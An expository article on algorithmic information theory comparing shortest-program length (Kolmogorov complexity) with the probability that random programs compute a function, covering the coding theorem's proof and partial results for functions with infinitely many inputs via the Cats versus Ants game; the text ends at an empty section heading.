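# Measuring the simplicity of functions: shortest description versus frequency among programs

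## What are the two measures of a function's simplicity?

Algorithmic information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the computer programs that produce it. It has two measures of a function's simplicity. Description length is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Code frequency is the probability that a randomly written program computes it. Description length is far better known, usually as Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Both measures formalize Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Machine learning researchers use both to explain why a system trained on a limited set of examples often gives right answers on examples outside that set.

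### A function and its programs

A function assigns an output to every input, regardless of how the output is computed. Sorting, for example, is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers in ascending order. Bubblesort computes it by repeatedly swapping adjacent numbers that are out of order until the list is sorted. Quicksort picks one number, splits the rest into smaller and larger numbers, and sorts each group the same way. The two programs have different lengths and running times, but they compute the same function. Each also has endless variants, since a programmer can reorder independent steps or add a line that has no effect.

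The sorting example comes from *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2022). He uses it to ask whether we should judge a function's simplicity by its single best program or by all its programs together.

### Programs written by coin flips

Suppose someone writes a program in 0s and 1s by tossing a fair coin for each digit. A particular program of n bits then has probability 2^-n. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if every string counts as a program, the programs of each length contribute a total of 1, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. This happens because the strings are not mutually exclusive outcomes. Tosses that begin 0110 contain the program 01 as well as the program 0110, and nothing marks where the program ends.

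The remedy is to require that no program be the beginning of another. A set of programs that meets this requirement is called prefix-free, and the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set. Anyone reading the tosses from left to right knows at once when a program is complete, and every endless run of tosses begins with exactly one of the four. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Without 111, the total would be 7/8, and a run of tosses beginning with 111 would yield no program.

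By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^-length over all members of any prefix-free set is at most 1. To see why, we can treat an endless run of tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The runs that begin with a given n-bit program then fill an interval of length 2^-n. In the example, 0 fills the interval from 0 to 1/2, 10 fills the interval from 1/2 to 3/4, and 110 and 111 each fill an interval of length 1/8 in the remaining quarter. Two such intervals can overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, which never happens in a prefix-free set. Since the intervals all lie between 0 and 1 without overlapping, their total length is at most 1.

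Chaitin (1975), in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, built this requirement into the machine. The program is written on a read-only tape, and the head that reads it moves only to the right. A run succeeds only if the machine halts with the head on the program's last square, so the program must itself encode where it ends. A second tape can hold an input, whose length does not count towards the program's.

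A program that marks its own end is a little longer than one that doesn't. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015), a survey of the field, puts the extra length for a string of n bits on the order of log n.

### The two definitions

Fix a programming language whose programs are prefix-free. The description length of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f:

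K(f) = min { length(p) : p computes f }

The code frequency of f, written P(f), is the probability that a program written by coin flips computes f:

P(f) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p that compute f

Comparing the two measures requires expressing the probability in bits. The frequency complexity of f is -log2 P(f), which rises by one bit each time the probability halves. Soares calls it "alt-complexity". The same definitions apply to a string of 0s and 1s, treated as a function that takes no input and outputs that string.

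A toy language with only the four programs above makes the definitions concrete.

| Program | Probability | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | reverses the list |
| 10 | 1/4 | sorts the list, by bubblesort |
| 110 | 1/8 | sorts the list, by quicksort |
| 111 | 1/8 | returns the list unchanged |

Sorting has a description length of 2 bits, because its shortest program is 10. Its code frequency is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, so its frequency complexity is about 1.42 bits. Reversal has only one program, so both measures equal 1 bit.

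Frequency complexity never exceeds description length. The sum that defines P(f) includes the shortest program, which contributes 2^-K(f), and every other term is positive. So P(f) is at least 2^-K(f), and taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives -log2 P(f) ≤ K(f). Chaitin lists this inequality among the immediate consequences of the definitions. Equality holds only when f has exactly one program. In a full programming language, every computable function has infinitely many programs, so frequency complexity is strictly lower.

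How far the frequency complexity falls below the description length depends on how many other programs compute the function and how long they are. If a function has two programs, both of 17 bits, its description length is 17. Its code frequency is 2 × 2^-17 = 2^-16, so its frequency complexity is 16, the same as if it had one 16-bit program. Likewise, 256 programs of n bits each count as one program of n-8 bits, because 256 is 2^8. Soares gives both examples. A much longer program has little effect on its own. Adding a 27-bit program to a 17-bit one lowers the frequency complexity by less than two thousandths of a bit, and it takes 1,024 programs of 27 bits to match the 17-bit program's share.

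Soares uses the example of code that draws a three-dimensional scene to explain why a function might count as simpler when many programs compute it. The programmer has to choose where to put the origin, such as the centre of the room or one of its corners, and which way the axes point. Writing these choices down lengthens the program, but any other choice would have given a program of about the same length that drew the same scene. It seems odd to count the scene as more complex because of a choice that doesn't affect it. Code frequency adds up the programs for all the conventions, so the bits spent on choosing among them cancel out.

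The frequency complexity of f, -log2 P(f) bits, is also how surprised someone would be to see f if they expected functions to turn up as often as random programs compute them. This surprise is a special case of cross-entropy, the average surprise of a forecaster whose probabilities differ from the true ones. Soares's post takes its title from this connection.

Both measures depend on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Call a machine U universal if it can simulate any other machine given a description of that machine. Let v be the description of some machine V. If a program p makes V output the string x, then v followed by p makes U output x, so K(x) measured on U is at most K(x) measured on V plus the length of v. Shen compares this to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file bundled with the program that unpacks it. The length of v does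 not depend on x. If V is also universal, the same argument works with U and V swapped, so the two values of K(x) agree "up to a constant", meaning that they differ by at most a fixed number of bits for every string. The theorem does not limit the size of this constant, which for two badly matched languages may be larger than the complexity of any string one cares about.

Neither measure is computable, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will halt. For a string, one can still run all programs side by side and add 2^-length to a running total whenever one halts with that string as its output. The total approaches the string's code frequency, which is therefore approximable from below, but nobody can tell how far the total still has to go. The length of the shortest such program found so far is an upper estimate of the string's description length, and it can only improve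 as the search continues.

### Why a learner needs such a measure

Generalisation means using examples, each an input paired with the right output, to answer well for inputs that were not among them. The examples alone never determine the answer. Consider the functions that assign 0 or 1 to each string of three bits. There are eight strings, and hence 256 functions. After five examples, eight functions still fit. On each of the three strings not yet seen, four of these functions give 0 and four give 1, so a learner that gives them equal weight has no reason to predict either value. Leon Lang concludes more generally, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, that prediction is impossible without some assumption about the world.

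Whatever makes a learner prefer one function to another when both fit the data is its inductive bias. It may be an explicit rule or a by-product of how someone built the learner. Bayesian statistics makes it explicit in the form of a prior, the weights that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees data. Bayes's rule then turns the prior probability of a hypothesis h into its probability in the light of data D:

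P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here P(D | h) is the probability of the data if h is true, and P(D) is a scaling factor that makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. When the hypotheses are functions and the examples contain no errors, P(D | h) is 1 for a function that fits the data and 0 for one that does not. The rule then gives probability 0 to every function that contradicts the data and scales up the probabilities of the others by the same factor, so any preference among the functions that fit comes from the prior.

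A learner can build its prior from description length, giving each function f weight 2^-K(f), or from code frequency, giving it weight P(f). The two priors can lead to different predictions. In an example adapted from Soares, the data have ruled out all but two functions. One has a single program of 4 bits and predicts that the next symbol is 0. The other has three programs of 5 bits each and predicts 1. By description length, the weights are 1/16 and 1/32, so the learner gives 0 a probability of two thirds. By code frequency, they are 2/32 and 3/32, so the learner gives 1 a probability of three fifths.

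### Where the measures came from

Code frequency goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who wanted a general theory of inductive reasoning. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) traces the idea to his technical report of November 1960. There he first assigned probability 2^-n to a sequence whose shortest description has n binary digits. He then summed over all descriptions instead, because some principles of induction count against discarding longer explanations. He at first dealt with the infinite total described above by using an extra factor that shrank as the strings grew longer. The theory first appeared in a journal in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), which has few rigorous results, as Solomonoff acknowledges in the abstract. The mathematician Leonid Levin later supplied the rigorous framework.

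*Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) describes the resulting prior as combining two old principles. The prior sums over all programs, which follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that agrees with the observations. It also weights each program by 2^-length, which favours simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends.

Kolmogorov started instead from the theory of information and randomness. His *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, published in Russian in 1965 and in English in 1968, added an algorithmic definition of information, based on the length of the shortest program, to the combinatorial and probabilistic ones. He had reached his results without knowing of Solomonoff's work, which he began to refer to in 1968. Gregory Chaitin, the third inventor, also defined complexity by the length of the shortest program. The shortest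 program became central to the field, but for Solomonoff it had been an auxiliary notion. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, calls it "a side product of his approach to induction".

Soares arrived at the sum over all programs by thinking about arbitrary conventions, and only afterwards noticed that he had reinvented Solomonoff's theory. He has given up description length as a measure of simplicity and recommends that others do the same, partly because he believes that the laws of physics look simpler by code frequency. Readers of his post replied that for finite strings the two measures agree up to a constant, a result of Levin's known as the coding theorem. Lang doubts that the theorem applies to the hypotheses Soares had in mind. If it does, choosing one measure over the other could change a learner's weights by at most a fixed factor, but if it doesn't, there could be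 no limit to how far the two priors differ.

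## Why do the two measures agree for finite outputs?

Frequency complexity never exceeds description length, and the coding theorem limits how far it can fall below. There is a constant c, which depends only on the universal machine, such that every finite string x satisfies

-log2 P(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ -log2 P(x) + c

In terms of probabilities, P(x) is at least 2^-K(x) and at most 2^c times that. The shortest program therefore contributes at least a fixed share, 2^-c, of the probability of x, however many other programs print x. Levin proved the theorem in 1974, and Chaitin's 1975 paper also contains a proof.

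The inequality on the right is harder to prove because it requires turning a high probability into a short program. The proof builds a code in which probable strings have short codewords and shows that one fixed machine can decode it. The codeword for x, together with a description of that machine, is a program for x.

### A code for known probabilities

If someone knew P(x) for every string x, the Shannon-Fano code, a standard construction from information theory, would be enough. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) describes it using intervals. Each string x gets an interval of length P(x), and the intervals sit side by side on the number line, starting at 0. They fit between 0 and 1 because the probabilities add up to at most 1.

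The coin-toss sequences that begin with a given n-bit codeword fill an interval of length 2^-n. Each string x gets the codeword with the longest interval that fits inside x's own interval, which has length P(x). The codeword's interval has length at least P(x)/4, so the codeword has at most -log2 P(x) + 2 bits. Since the intervals for different strings do not overlap, no codeword is the beginning of another.

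But P(x) can only be approximated from below, so the proof assigns codewords using provisional estimates. Whenever the estimate for x has grown enough, x receives an additional, shorter codeword. A string may end up with many codewords, which is allowed as long as all the codewords fit between 0 and 1.

### Running all programs at once

To estimate the probabilities, an algorithm has to find the programs that halt. It does this by interleaving their runs, which is called dovetailing, because if it ran them one after another, the first program that runs forever would block all the rest. The algorithm goes through the strings of 0s and 1s in order of length and treats each as a possible program. In round t, it runs the first t programs for t steps each. If the program in position 50 halts after 9,000 steps, for example, the algorithm detects this in round 9,000. It eventually finds every halting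 program, but it never establishes that the remaining ones will not halt.

The algorithm estimates P(x) by summing 2^-length over the programs that have so far halted with output x. The estimate rises towards P(x) and never exceeds it.

### A new codeword at each power of two

The algorithm assigns a codeword of n + 1 bits to x when the estimate for x first reaches 2^-n. If the estimate jumps past several powers of two at once, x gets a codeword only for the largest of them.

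Suppose that exactly eight programs print x, and that each has 10 bits. Then P(x) is 8 × 2^-10 = 2^-7. The estimate passes four powers of two on its way there:

| Programs that have printed x | Estimate of P(x) | Length of the new codeword | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^-10 | 11 bits | 00000000000 |
| 2 | 2^-9 | 10 bits | 0000000001 |
| 4 | 2^-8 | 9 bits | 000000001 |
| 8 | 2^-7 | 8 bits | 00000001 |

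The third, fifth, sixth and seventh programs to halt do not raise the estimate to a new power of two, so they add no codeword. The last column shows the codewords x would get if no other string had received any in the meantime. If others had, x would get different codewords of the same lengths. Chaitin's version requires the estimate to be strictly greater than the power of two, so it would stop at 9 bits here.

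Let 2^-N be the largest power of two that the estimate for x reaches. The shortest codeword for x then has N + 1 bits. P(x) cannot be greater than 2^-(N-1), because the estimate would then eventually reach that power too. So N - 1 is at most -log2 P(x), and the shortest codeword has at most -log2 P(x) + 2 bits.

It remains to check that the codewords satisfy Kraft's inequality. Those for x all have different lengths, and none is shorter than N + 1 bits. The sum of 2^-length over them is therefore at most

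2^-(N+1) + 2^-(N+2) + 2^-(N+3) + ... = 2^-N

which is at most P(x), because the estimate did reach 2^-N. In the example, the sum is 15/2048, just under the 16/2048 that P(x) allows. Adding up over all strings gives a total of at most the sum of all P(x), which is at most 1. The extra bit in each codeword is there for this purpose. With codewords of n bits instead of n + 1, the total could be nearly 2.

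### Fitting the codewords together

Kraft's inequality guarantees that a prefix-free set with the required lengths exists. If we knew all the lengths beforehand, we could sort them and cut off intervals from left to right, starting with the longest interval. But the algorithm must choose each codeword as the need arises, before later lengths are available, and it cannot change its earlier choices.

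A poor choice of codewords can waste space. Suppose the algorithm first needs two 2-bit codewords and picks 00 and 10. Half of the line is still free, but in two separate quarters. If the next codeword must have 1 bit, neither 0 nor 1 is available, because each begins a codeword already in use. If the algorithm had picked 00 and 01, the codeword 1 would still be free.

Shen treats the task as computer memory allocation. The algorithm keeps a list of free intervals, each belonging to a single possible codeword, with no two of the same length. The list starts with one interval, the whole line. When the algorithm needs an interval of length w, it takes the shortest free one that is long enough. If that interval has length exactly w, the algorithm uses it whole. If it has a greater length v, the algorithm cuts it into pieces of length w, w, 2w, 4w and so on up to v/2, uses one of the two pieces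 of length w, and puts the rest on the free list.

The free intervals still all have different lengths after the cut. The new ones have lengths from w to v/2, and no free interval had a length in that range before, or the algorithm would have chosen it instead of the longer one.

This rule always finds a long enough free interval. Suppose that no free interval had length w or more. The free lengths would then be different powers of two, all below w, so their sum would be less than w/2 + w/4 + w/8 + ... = w. Fitting in an interval of length w would therefore make the codewords' intervals add up to more than 1, which contradicts the calculation above.

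Gács uses a simpler rule. He cuts off consecutive intervals from the left, whether or not they belong to single codewords, and then picks the longest codeword interval inside each. This wastes some space, so the codewords are slightly longer, up to -log2 P(x) + 4 bits, but the theorem only has to hold up to a constant.

### The decoder and the constant

A machine can decode any of these codewords by dovetailing the programs in the same order, which reproduces the same assignments. Whenever the bits it has read are the beginning of a longer codeword already assigned, it reads one more bit. Once the bits match a complete codeword, it prints the corresponding string and halts. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the machine can halt at the first match, and the inputs on which it halts form a prefix-free set.

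The decoder contains instructions for dovetailing and for choosing codewords, but no information about any particular x. Let d be the length of its description on the universal machine. Then that description followed by the shortest codeword for x is a program for x, and

K(x) ≤ d + (-log2 P(x) + 2)

This is the coding theorem with c = d + 2, where d depends on the universal machine. In the discussion thread *Relaxing Levin's Coding Theorem*, Leuenberger (2024) notes that the 4-bit constant in a standard textbook is for a machine contrived for the proof, and expects the constant to be much larger for a simple universal machine.

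In the example, x has a program of 8 + d bits. It already had programs of 10 bits, so the theorem adds nothing new unless d is less than 2. The theorem becomes useful when x has very many long programs. If 2^300 programs of 1,000 bits each print x, their combined probability is 2^-700, so x must also have a program of at most 702 + d bits.

### The step that carries the proof

The argument depends on being able to confirm that a program has printed x. Once a program halts, its output is complete and its contribution to P(x) is certain, so P(x) can be approximated from below. Chaitin expresses this using statements of the form "P(x) > r", where r is a fraction. An algorithm can list all the true ones, because it can list all the programs that halt.

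If an estimate could fall as well as rise, the algorithm might give x a short codeword and later have to lower its estimate of x's probability. It couldn't take the codeword back, because the decoder might already have read it and printed x. Such mistakes could use up the whole line, leaving no room for other codewords. This proof does not carry over to functions with infinitely many inputs, because a program for such a function never finishes producing its outputs.

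The proof for finite strings also applies to weights that don't come from coin-flip programs. It uses only the facts that the values of P add up to at most 1 and that a program can approximate them from below. Any other weights w(x) with these properties give K(x) ≤ -log2 w(x) + c, where c depends on w as well as on the machine.

Shen applies this to strings in which 0s and 1s are not equally common. Each string x of length n gets a weight equal to the probability that a biased coin produces it, divided by a constant multiple of n^2 so that the weights of all strings sum to less than 1. For a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a string of 1,000 bits with 900 1s gets a weight of about 2^-489, apart from a constant factor. So every such string has a program of about 489 bits plus a constant, even if it has no other pattern. The decoder recovers the string from its codeword, so nobody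 has to find the program by inspecting the string.

The weights can also come from another programming language. If P_V(x) is the code frequency of x on a machine V, then K(x) on the universal machine is at most -log2 P_V(x) plus a constant. Since P(x) is at least 2^-K(x), P(x) is at least a fixed fraction of P_V(x). Switching universal machines therefore changes code frequency by at most a constant factor, and description length by at most a constant number of bits. Chaitin derives this from the coding theorem.

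### Many long programs guarantee a short one

By the coding theorem, a string with enough long programs must also have a shorter one. This is not obvious in advance, because many long programs could conceivably print a string that no short program prints. Soares counted 256 programs of n bits as one program of n-8 bits, and the theorem guarantees that a string with 256 such programs has a program of at most n-8 bits plus a constant.

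The theorem also limits how many programs for x can be nearly as short as the shortest. Every program for x of at most K(x) + m bits contributes at least 2^-(K(x)+m) to P(x), and P(x) is at most 2^c × 2^-K(x), so there are at most 2^(m+c) such programs. Chaitin states this bound. When m is 0, it means that no string has more than 2^c shortest programs. Gács also estimates the number of programs for x of exactly n bits. For every n from K(x) upwards, this number is 2^(n-K(x,n)) up to a constant factor, where K(x,n) is the description length of x and n together.

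Padding a program with bits that it reads and then ignores raises the probability of its output x by at most a constant factor, so the two measures still agree. There are 2^k ways to fill in k ignored bits, and each makes the program 2^-k times as probable, so these two factors cancel. But a prefix-free program has to encode where it ends, so it must also specify k, which takes K(k) bits. This keeps the total over all padding lengths finite. Up to a constant factor, padding of length k contributes 2^-(K(x)+K(k)) to the probability of x. The sum of 2^-K(k) over all k is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so padding of all lengths together contributes at most a constant times 2^-K(x).

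### The error for plain programs

The coding theorem no longer holds to within a constant if K(x) is replaced by plain description length C(x), the length of the shortest program for x when programs need not be prefix-free. A plain machine can copy its input to its output, so C(x) is at most n plus a constant for every string x of n bits. K(x) has no such bound. If it did, each of the 2^n strings of n bits would contribute at least 2^-n times a fixed positive constant to the sum of 2^-K(x). The strings of each length would together contribute at least that constant, so the sum would be infinite, contradicting Kraft's inequality.

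A prefix-free program that copies a string must also encode the string's length. Shen describes a simple method: write the length in binary with every digit doubled, then 01 to mark the end of the number, and then the string itself. The length of a million-bit string has 20 binary digits, so this adds 42 bits. More efficient schemes add fewer bits, but the number still grows with the string's length n. According to Chaitin, the greatest description length among n-bit strings is n + K(n) up to a constant, and most n-bit strings come close to it.

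For most strings x of length n, then, K(x) exceeds C(x) by about K(n) bits or more. K(n) is greater than log2 n for infinitely many n, since otherwise 2^-K(n) would be at least 1/n from some point on and its sum would be infinite, like the sum of 1/n. No constant therefore bounds the gap, but it is at most of the order of log n, so C(x) matches -log2 P(x) up to a logarithmic error.

### Functions with finitely many inputs

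A Boolean function of n inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n strings of n bits. If we list these strings in a standard order and write down the function's outputs, we get a string of 2^n bits called the function's truth table. For example, the majority function of three inputs gives 1 when at least two inputs are 1. Its outputs for 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111 form the truth table 00010111.

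To apply the coding theorem, we need to convert programs for the function into programs for its table. A short wrapper does this by running a given program on all 2^n inputs and printing the outputs in order. Another wrapper does the reverse by running a program that prints the table and looking up the entry for the given input. Each wrapper adds a fixed number of bits to every program, so the function and its table have the same description length up to a constant and the same code frequency up to a constant factor.

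The first wrapper needs n as an input, because a program for f may not specify it. For example, a program that returns the parity of its input (1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise) can work for inputs of any length, so it doesn't specify that the table should be for n = 10. We can supply n on a second tape, which doesn't count towards the program's length. K(f | n) is then the length of the shortest program that computes f when n is on that tape, and P(f | n) is the probability that a coin-flip program does so.

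The proof of the coding theorem applies with almost no change. The algorithm dovetails the programs with n on the second tape and runs each on all 2^n combinations of input values. Once a program has halted on all of them, its outputs determine which function of n inputs it computes, and the algorithm adds the program's probability to the estimate for that function. The decoder also has n on its second tape, so its length does not depend on n. On a universal machine, therefore, K(f | n) and -log2 P(f | n) differ by at most a constant that is the same for every n and every Boolean function of n inputs. The same argument covers any function with finitely many possible inputs and finite outputs, provided the machine receives a list of those inputs.

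Whether the coding theorem holds for P(f | n) depends on how P(f | n) is defined. In *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, Vitányi (2012) proves conditional versions of the theorem, but shows that none exists under the classic definition, which divides the joint probability of f and n by the probability of n.

The coding theorem fails for conditional probabilities if we define them by the classic ratio, which divides the probability of a pair by the probability of the given item. A shortest program for n also reveals K(n), which is the program's length, so the pair of n and K(n) is about as probable as n alone. The ratio therefore gives K(n) a conditional probability above some fixed positive value for every n. If the coding theorem held for this ratio, a program of bounded length could always find K(n) from n, but Chaitin proves that no such bound exists. Defining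 P(f | n) by coin-flip programs that run with n on the second tape avoids the problem.

For ten inputs, the truth table has 1,024 bits and there are 2^1024 functions. Fewer than 2^1014 programs have fewer than 1,014 bits, so more than 99.9% of the functions have a description length of at least 1,014 bits. Each of these functions has a probability of at most 2^-1014 times a constant factor, by the coding theorem. Parity has a short program that works for any number of inputs, so its probability always stays above a fixed value. For three inputs, the table has only 8 bits, so the constant could easily exceed the differences between functions.

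## Do they still agree for functions with infinitely many inputs?

The proof of the coding theorem does not extend to functions with infinitely many inputs, such as sorting, which accepts lists of any length. Results on a closely related problem imply that the description length of such a function is at most about twice its frequency complexity. No one knows whether the two differ by at most a constant, as they do for finite strings.

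### Where the proof stops

The proof for finite strings depends on confirming that a program has printed x. For sorting, an algorithm would have to confirm that a program sorts every list correctly. It can test the program on any finite number of lists, but a program that sorts the first million correctly may still fail on the next one.

Lang raises this objection in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, against the readers of Soares's post who claimed that the two measures differ only by a constant. He cites Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless every computable function has the property or none does.

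The proof would still work with an algorithm that eventually confirmed every program for f, even if it never ruled out the others. In general, even that is impossible. For any program q, we can write a second program that takes a number t, runs q for t steps, and returns 1 if q has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The second program computes the constant zero function exactly when q never halts. An algorithm that could confirm every program for the constant zero function could therefore confirm that q never halts. Running q confirms that it halts, if it does. Doing both in parallel would decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

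The code frequency of a function therefore seems impossible to approximate from below, which leaves the proof without reliable estimates for assigning codewords. Lang concludes that the coding theorem probably fails for functions, "unless there is an entirely different proof strategy that succeeds". His argument undermines the usual proof but does not refute the theorem for functions. A refutation would need a series of functions with larger and larger gaps between the two measures, because the gap for any single function is only a fixed number of bits.

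### Machines that list a set forever

Mathematicians have studied a similar problem for sets of natural numbers since the 1950s. A machine lists a set by printing its members in any order, and it may run forever. Someone watching the machine can't tell whether the next number it prints will fall outside the intended set, just as someone testing a sorting program can't tell whether it will fail on the next input.

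*Enumerating Complexity Revisited*, by Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov, compares two measures of a set S. D(S), which corresponds to description length, is the length of the shortest input on which a fixed machine prints exactly the members of S. R(S) is the probability that a fixed machine prints exactly those members when it reads an endless sequence of coin tosses, so -log2 R(S) corresponds to frequency complexity.

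As with functions, a short description guarantees a high probability. The tosses may begin with the shortest input for S, written so that the machine can detect where it ends. Marking the end takes extra bits, so -log2 R(S) is at most D(S) plus a term of order log D(S).

The converse is much harder. De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved in 1956 that if R(S) is positive, some deterministic program lists S. One proof uses a majority vote. When R(S) is positive, there is a finite run of tosses u such that more than half of the infinite runs beginning with u make the machine list S. A deterministic program can simulate all the continuations of u in parallel and print a number once more than half of them, by probability, have printed it. This lists exactly S, because the continuations that list S are a majority and they print every member of S and no other number.

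This program has to contain u, and u may be far longer than -log2 R(S). The argument therefore doesn't rule out a set that has a fairly high probability but requires a very long program. According to Shekhovtsov and colleagues, the 1956 proof gives no bound on D(S) either.

In the 1970s, Robert Solovay found the first bound, showing that D(S) is at most 3H + 2 log H + c, where H is -log2 R(S) and c is a constant. Nikolay Vereshchagin later lowered the bound to 2H + 2 log H + c for finite sets. The first version of *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (Shekhovtsov and Zakharov, 2023) gives the error terms for both bounds. Shekhovtsov and Zakharov then extended the factor of 2 to infinite sets, and the current version, which has Vereshchagin as a third author, contains a new proof.

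If random coin tosses produce a set with probability 2^-100, Solovay's result guarantees a program of about 300 bits for it, and the newer result guarantees one of about 200 bits, ignoring smaller terms. An exact analogue of the coding theorem would guarantee a program of 100 bits plus a constant.

### Cats and ants

The factor 2 comes from counting pieces in a game called Cats versus Ants. The positions on the board are the finite sets of natural numbers. A piece can move only from a set to a larger set that contains it. Bob has one unit of ants, which he can divide as finely as he likes, and Alice has a fixed number of cats. All the pieces start at the empty set, and Bob moves first. Alice wins if, after each of her moves, every position with at least a fraction ε of the ants also has a cat.

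Each ant represents a possible run of coin tosses. It sits at the set of numbers the randomised machine has printed so far on that run, so it moves whenever the machine prints a new number. The cats represent deterministic programs, which also can add numbers to their lists but can't remove any.

Suppose Alice has a computable strategy that wins with k cats, and let F be a finite set whose probability is greater than ε. From some point on, at least a fraction ε of the ants will stay at F, so Alice must keep a cat there. She has only finitely many cats, and a cat that leaves F can't return, so one of them must stay at F forever. A deterministic machine can simulate the whole game and print the numbers in the set where that cat currently sits. Its only inputs are ε and the cat's number, and the cat's number takes about log2 k bits.

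Alice can win with on the order of (1/ε)^2 cats. The cat's number then takes about 2 log2(1/ε) bits, and since ε can be close to the probability of F, D(F) is at most about 2 times -log2 R(F). If c(1/ε)^α cats are enough, where c is a constant, α replaces the factor 2. Specifying ε takes only a logarithmic number of further bits.

Alice needs at least 1/ε cats, because on his first move Bob can put a fraction ε of the ants at each of 1/ε sets ({1}, {2}, {3} and so on), and each of these sets needs a cat. Sometimes 1/ε cats are too few. For example, Bob wins against four cats when ε is 1/4. A cat that follows one group of ants can't go back for those that stayed behind, and Bob can later combine them into a new group that the cat can't reach.

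The answer is unknown for numbers of cats between 1/ε and (1/ε)^2. If Bob could beat (1/ε)^1.5 cats for arbitrarily small ε, for example, there would be infinitely many finite sets for which D(F) is at least about 1.5 times -log2 R(F). Solovay had used a related game, devised by the logician Donald Martin, which also needs at most on the order of (1/ε)^2 pieces. Ageev later proved that a smaller order is not enough in Martin's game, so that game cannot yield a factor below 2. His proof does not apply to Cats versus Ants, which might need fewer pieces.

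### From finite sets to infinite ones

The argument above works only if the ants come to rest, but when a machine lists an infinite set, its ants keep moving forever. Solovay dealt with this by looking only at the numbers from 0 to n, and only at what the machine had printed after a certain number of steps. His program needed about -log2 R(S) additional bits to determine how many steps were enough for each n, so his factor was 3 instead of 2.

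Shekhovtsov and colleagues avoid this cost by giving each ant a slow copy that trails behind it. Let S be an infinite set with a probability of at least 2^-k. The cats are now the inputs of at most l bits to the deterministic machine, so there are fewer than 2^(l+1) of them. The slow copies start at the empty set, free to be moved, and they follow two rules:

- If free copies with a total mass of at least 2^(-k-2) are at subsets of some finite set F, while their ants have already reached F or gone beyond it, all these copies move to F and freeze there.
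- If a cat is at a set where frozen copies sit, the copies become free again and jump to where their ants are now.

The copies of the ants that list S cannot all end up free forever. If they did, each would have come to rest at a finite subset of S, because a free copy stays where it is until it freezes. For a large enough n, copies with a mass of at least 2^(-k-2) would then be at subsets of F, the set of members of S up to n. Their ants would eventually pass F, and the rule for freezing would apply, so these copies could not have stayed free.

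At least one copy must therefore either freeze for good or become free again infinitely often. If it becomes free infinitely often, some cat releases it infinitely often, because there are only finitely many cats. At each release, the cat is at the same set as the copy. That set contains only members of S, and it includes everything the ant had printed by the previous release. These sets grow to include every member of S, so the cat lists exactly S, and D(S) is at most l.

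Suppose instead that the copy permanently stops changing at a finite set F. Then no input of at most l bits lists F. The copies that stopped with it also stay at F, and their mass is at least 2^(-k-2), so a randomised machine that prints the positions of the slow copies lists F with at least this probability. If we choose l according to the bound for finite sets, any finite set with this probability has a program of at most l bits. This contradicts the fact that no such input lists F, so the case cannot occur, and D(S) is at most l.

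So any factor proved for finite sets also holds for infinite sets. The machine that moves the slow copies needs the values of k and l, which adds only a logarithmic number of bits. Shekhovtsov and colleagues also show that every set S that a program can list has a finite subset that needs at least as long a program as S and is almost as probable, up to a logarithmic term in the exponent. The best possible factor therefore depends only on finite sets, and it is at least 1 and at most 2.

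### From sets to functions

The results on sets apply to functions because every function has a graph, the set of all its input-output pairs, and each pair can be coded as one natural number. For example, the graph of sorting contains the pair with input (3, 1, 2) and output (1, 2, 3), and one pair for every other list.

Let f be a function with infinitely many inputs. A randomised machine can read a program from its coin tosses, run it on all inputs in parallel, and print each input-output pair it finds. It prints exactly the graph of f whenever the tosses begin with a program for f, which happens with probability P(f). The probability R of the graph is therefore at least a constant times P(f). By the theorem on sets, some input of at most about -2 log2 P(f) bits then makes the deterministic machine list the graph.

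This input can serve as a program for f. Given an input x, a short wrapper runs the listing machine until a pair beginning with x appears, and returns the other member of the pair. The program must also mark where it ends, which adds only a logarithmic number of bits. With h for the frequency complexity -log2 P(f), the result is

h ≤ K(f) ≤ 2h + O(log h)

where O(log h) stands for a term that grows no faster than a constant times log h. The argument never needs to confirm that a program computes f, so it gets round Lang's objection, though with a weaker conclusion than the coding theorem.

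The bound limits how much the two measures can differ. If a function's frequency complexity is 1,000 bits, the bound allows its shortest program to be about 2,000 bits long, but not 10,000, unless the constants are very large.

The results on sets do not establish an unbounded gap between the two measures. The only general lower bound that Shekhovtsov and colleagues report for Cats versus Ants is on the order of 1/ε, as expected if the measures agreed up to a constant. An unbounded gap would roughly correspond to Bob beating C/ε cats for every constant C, so his victory over four cats is not enough. Their theorems also have logarithmic error terms, so they could not distinguish a constant gap from one that grows very slowly.

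Even if someone proved such a gap for sets, it might not carry over to functions that give an output for every input. The graph of such a function contains exactly one pair for each input, so Bob would have fewer ways to move the ants. For instance, two ants that had printed different outputs for the same input could never meet again.

### Beginnings of infinite sequences

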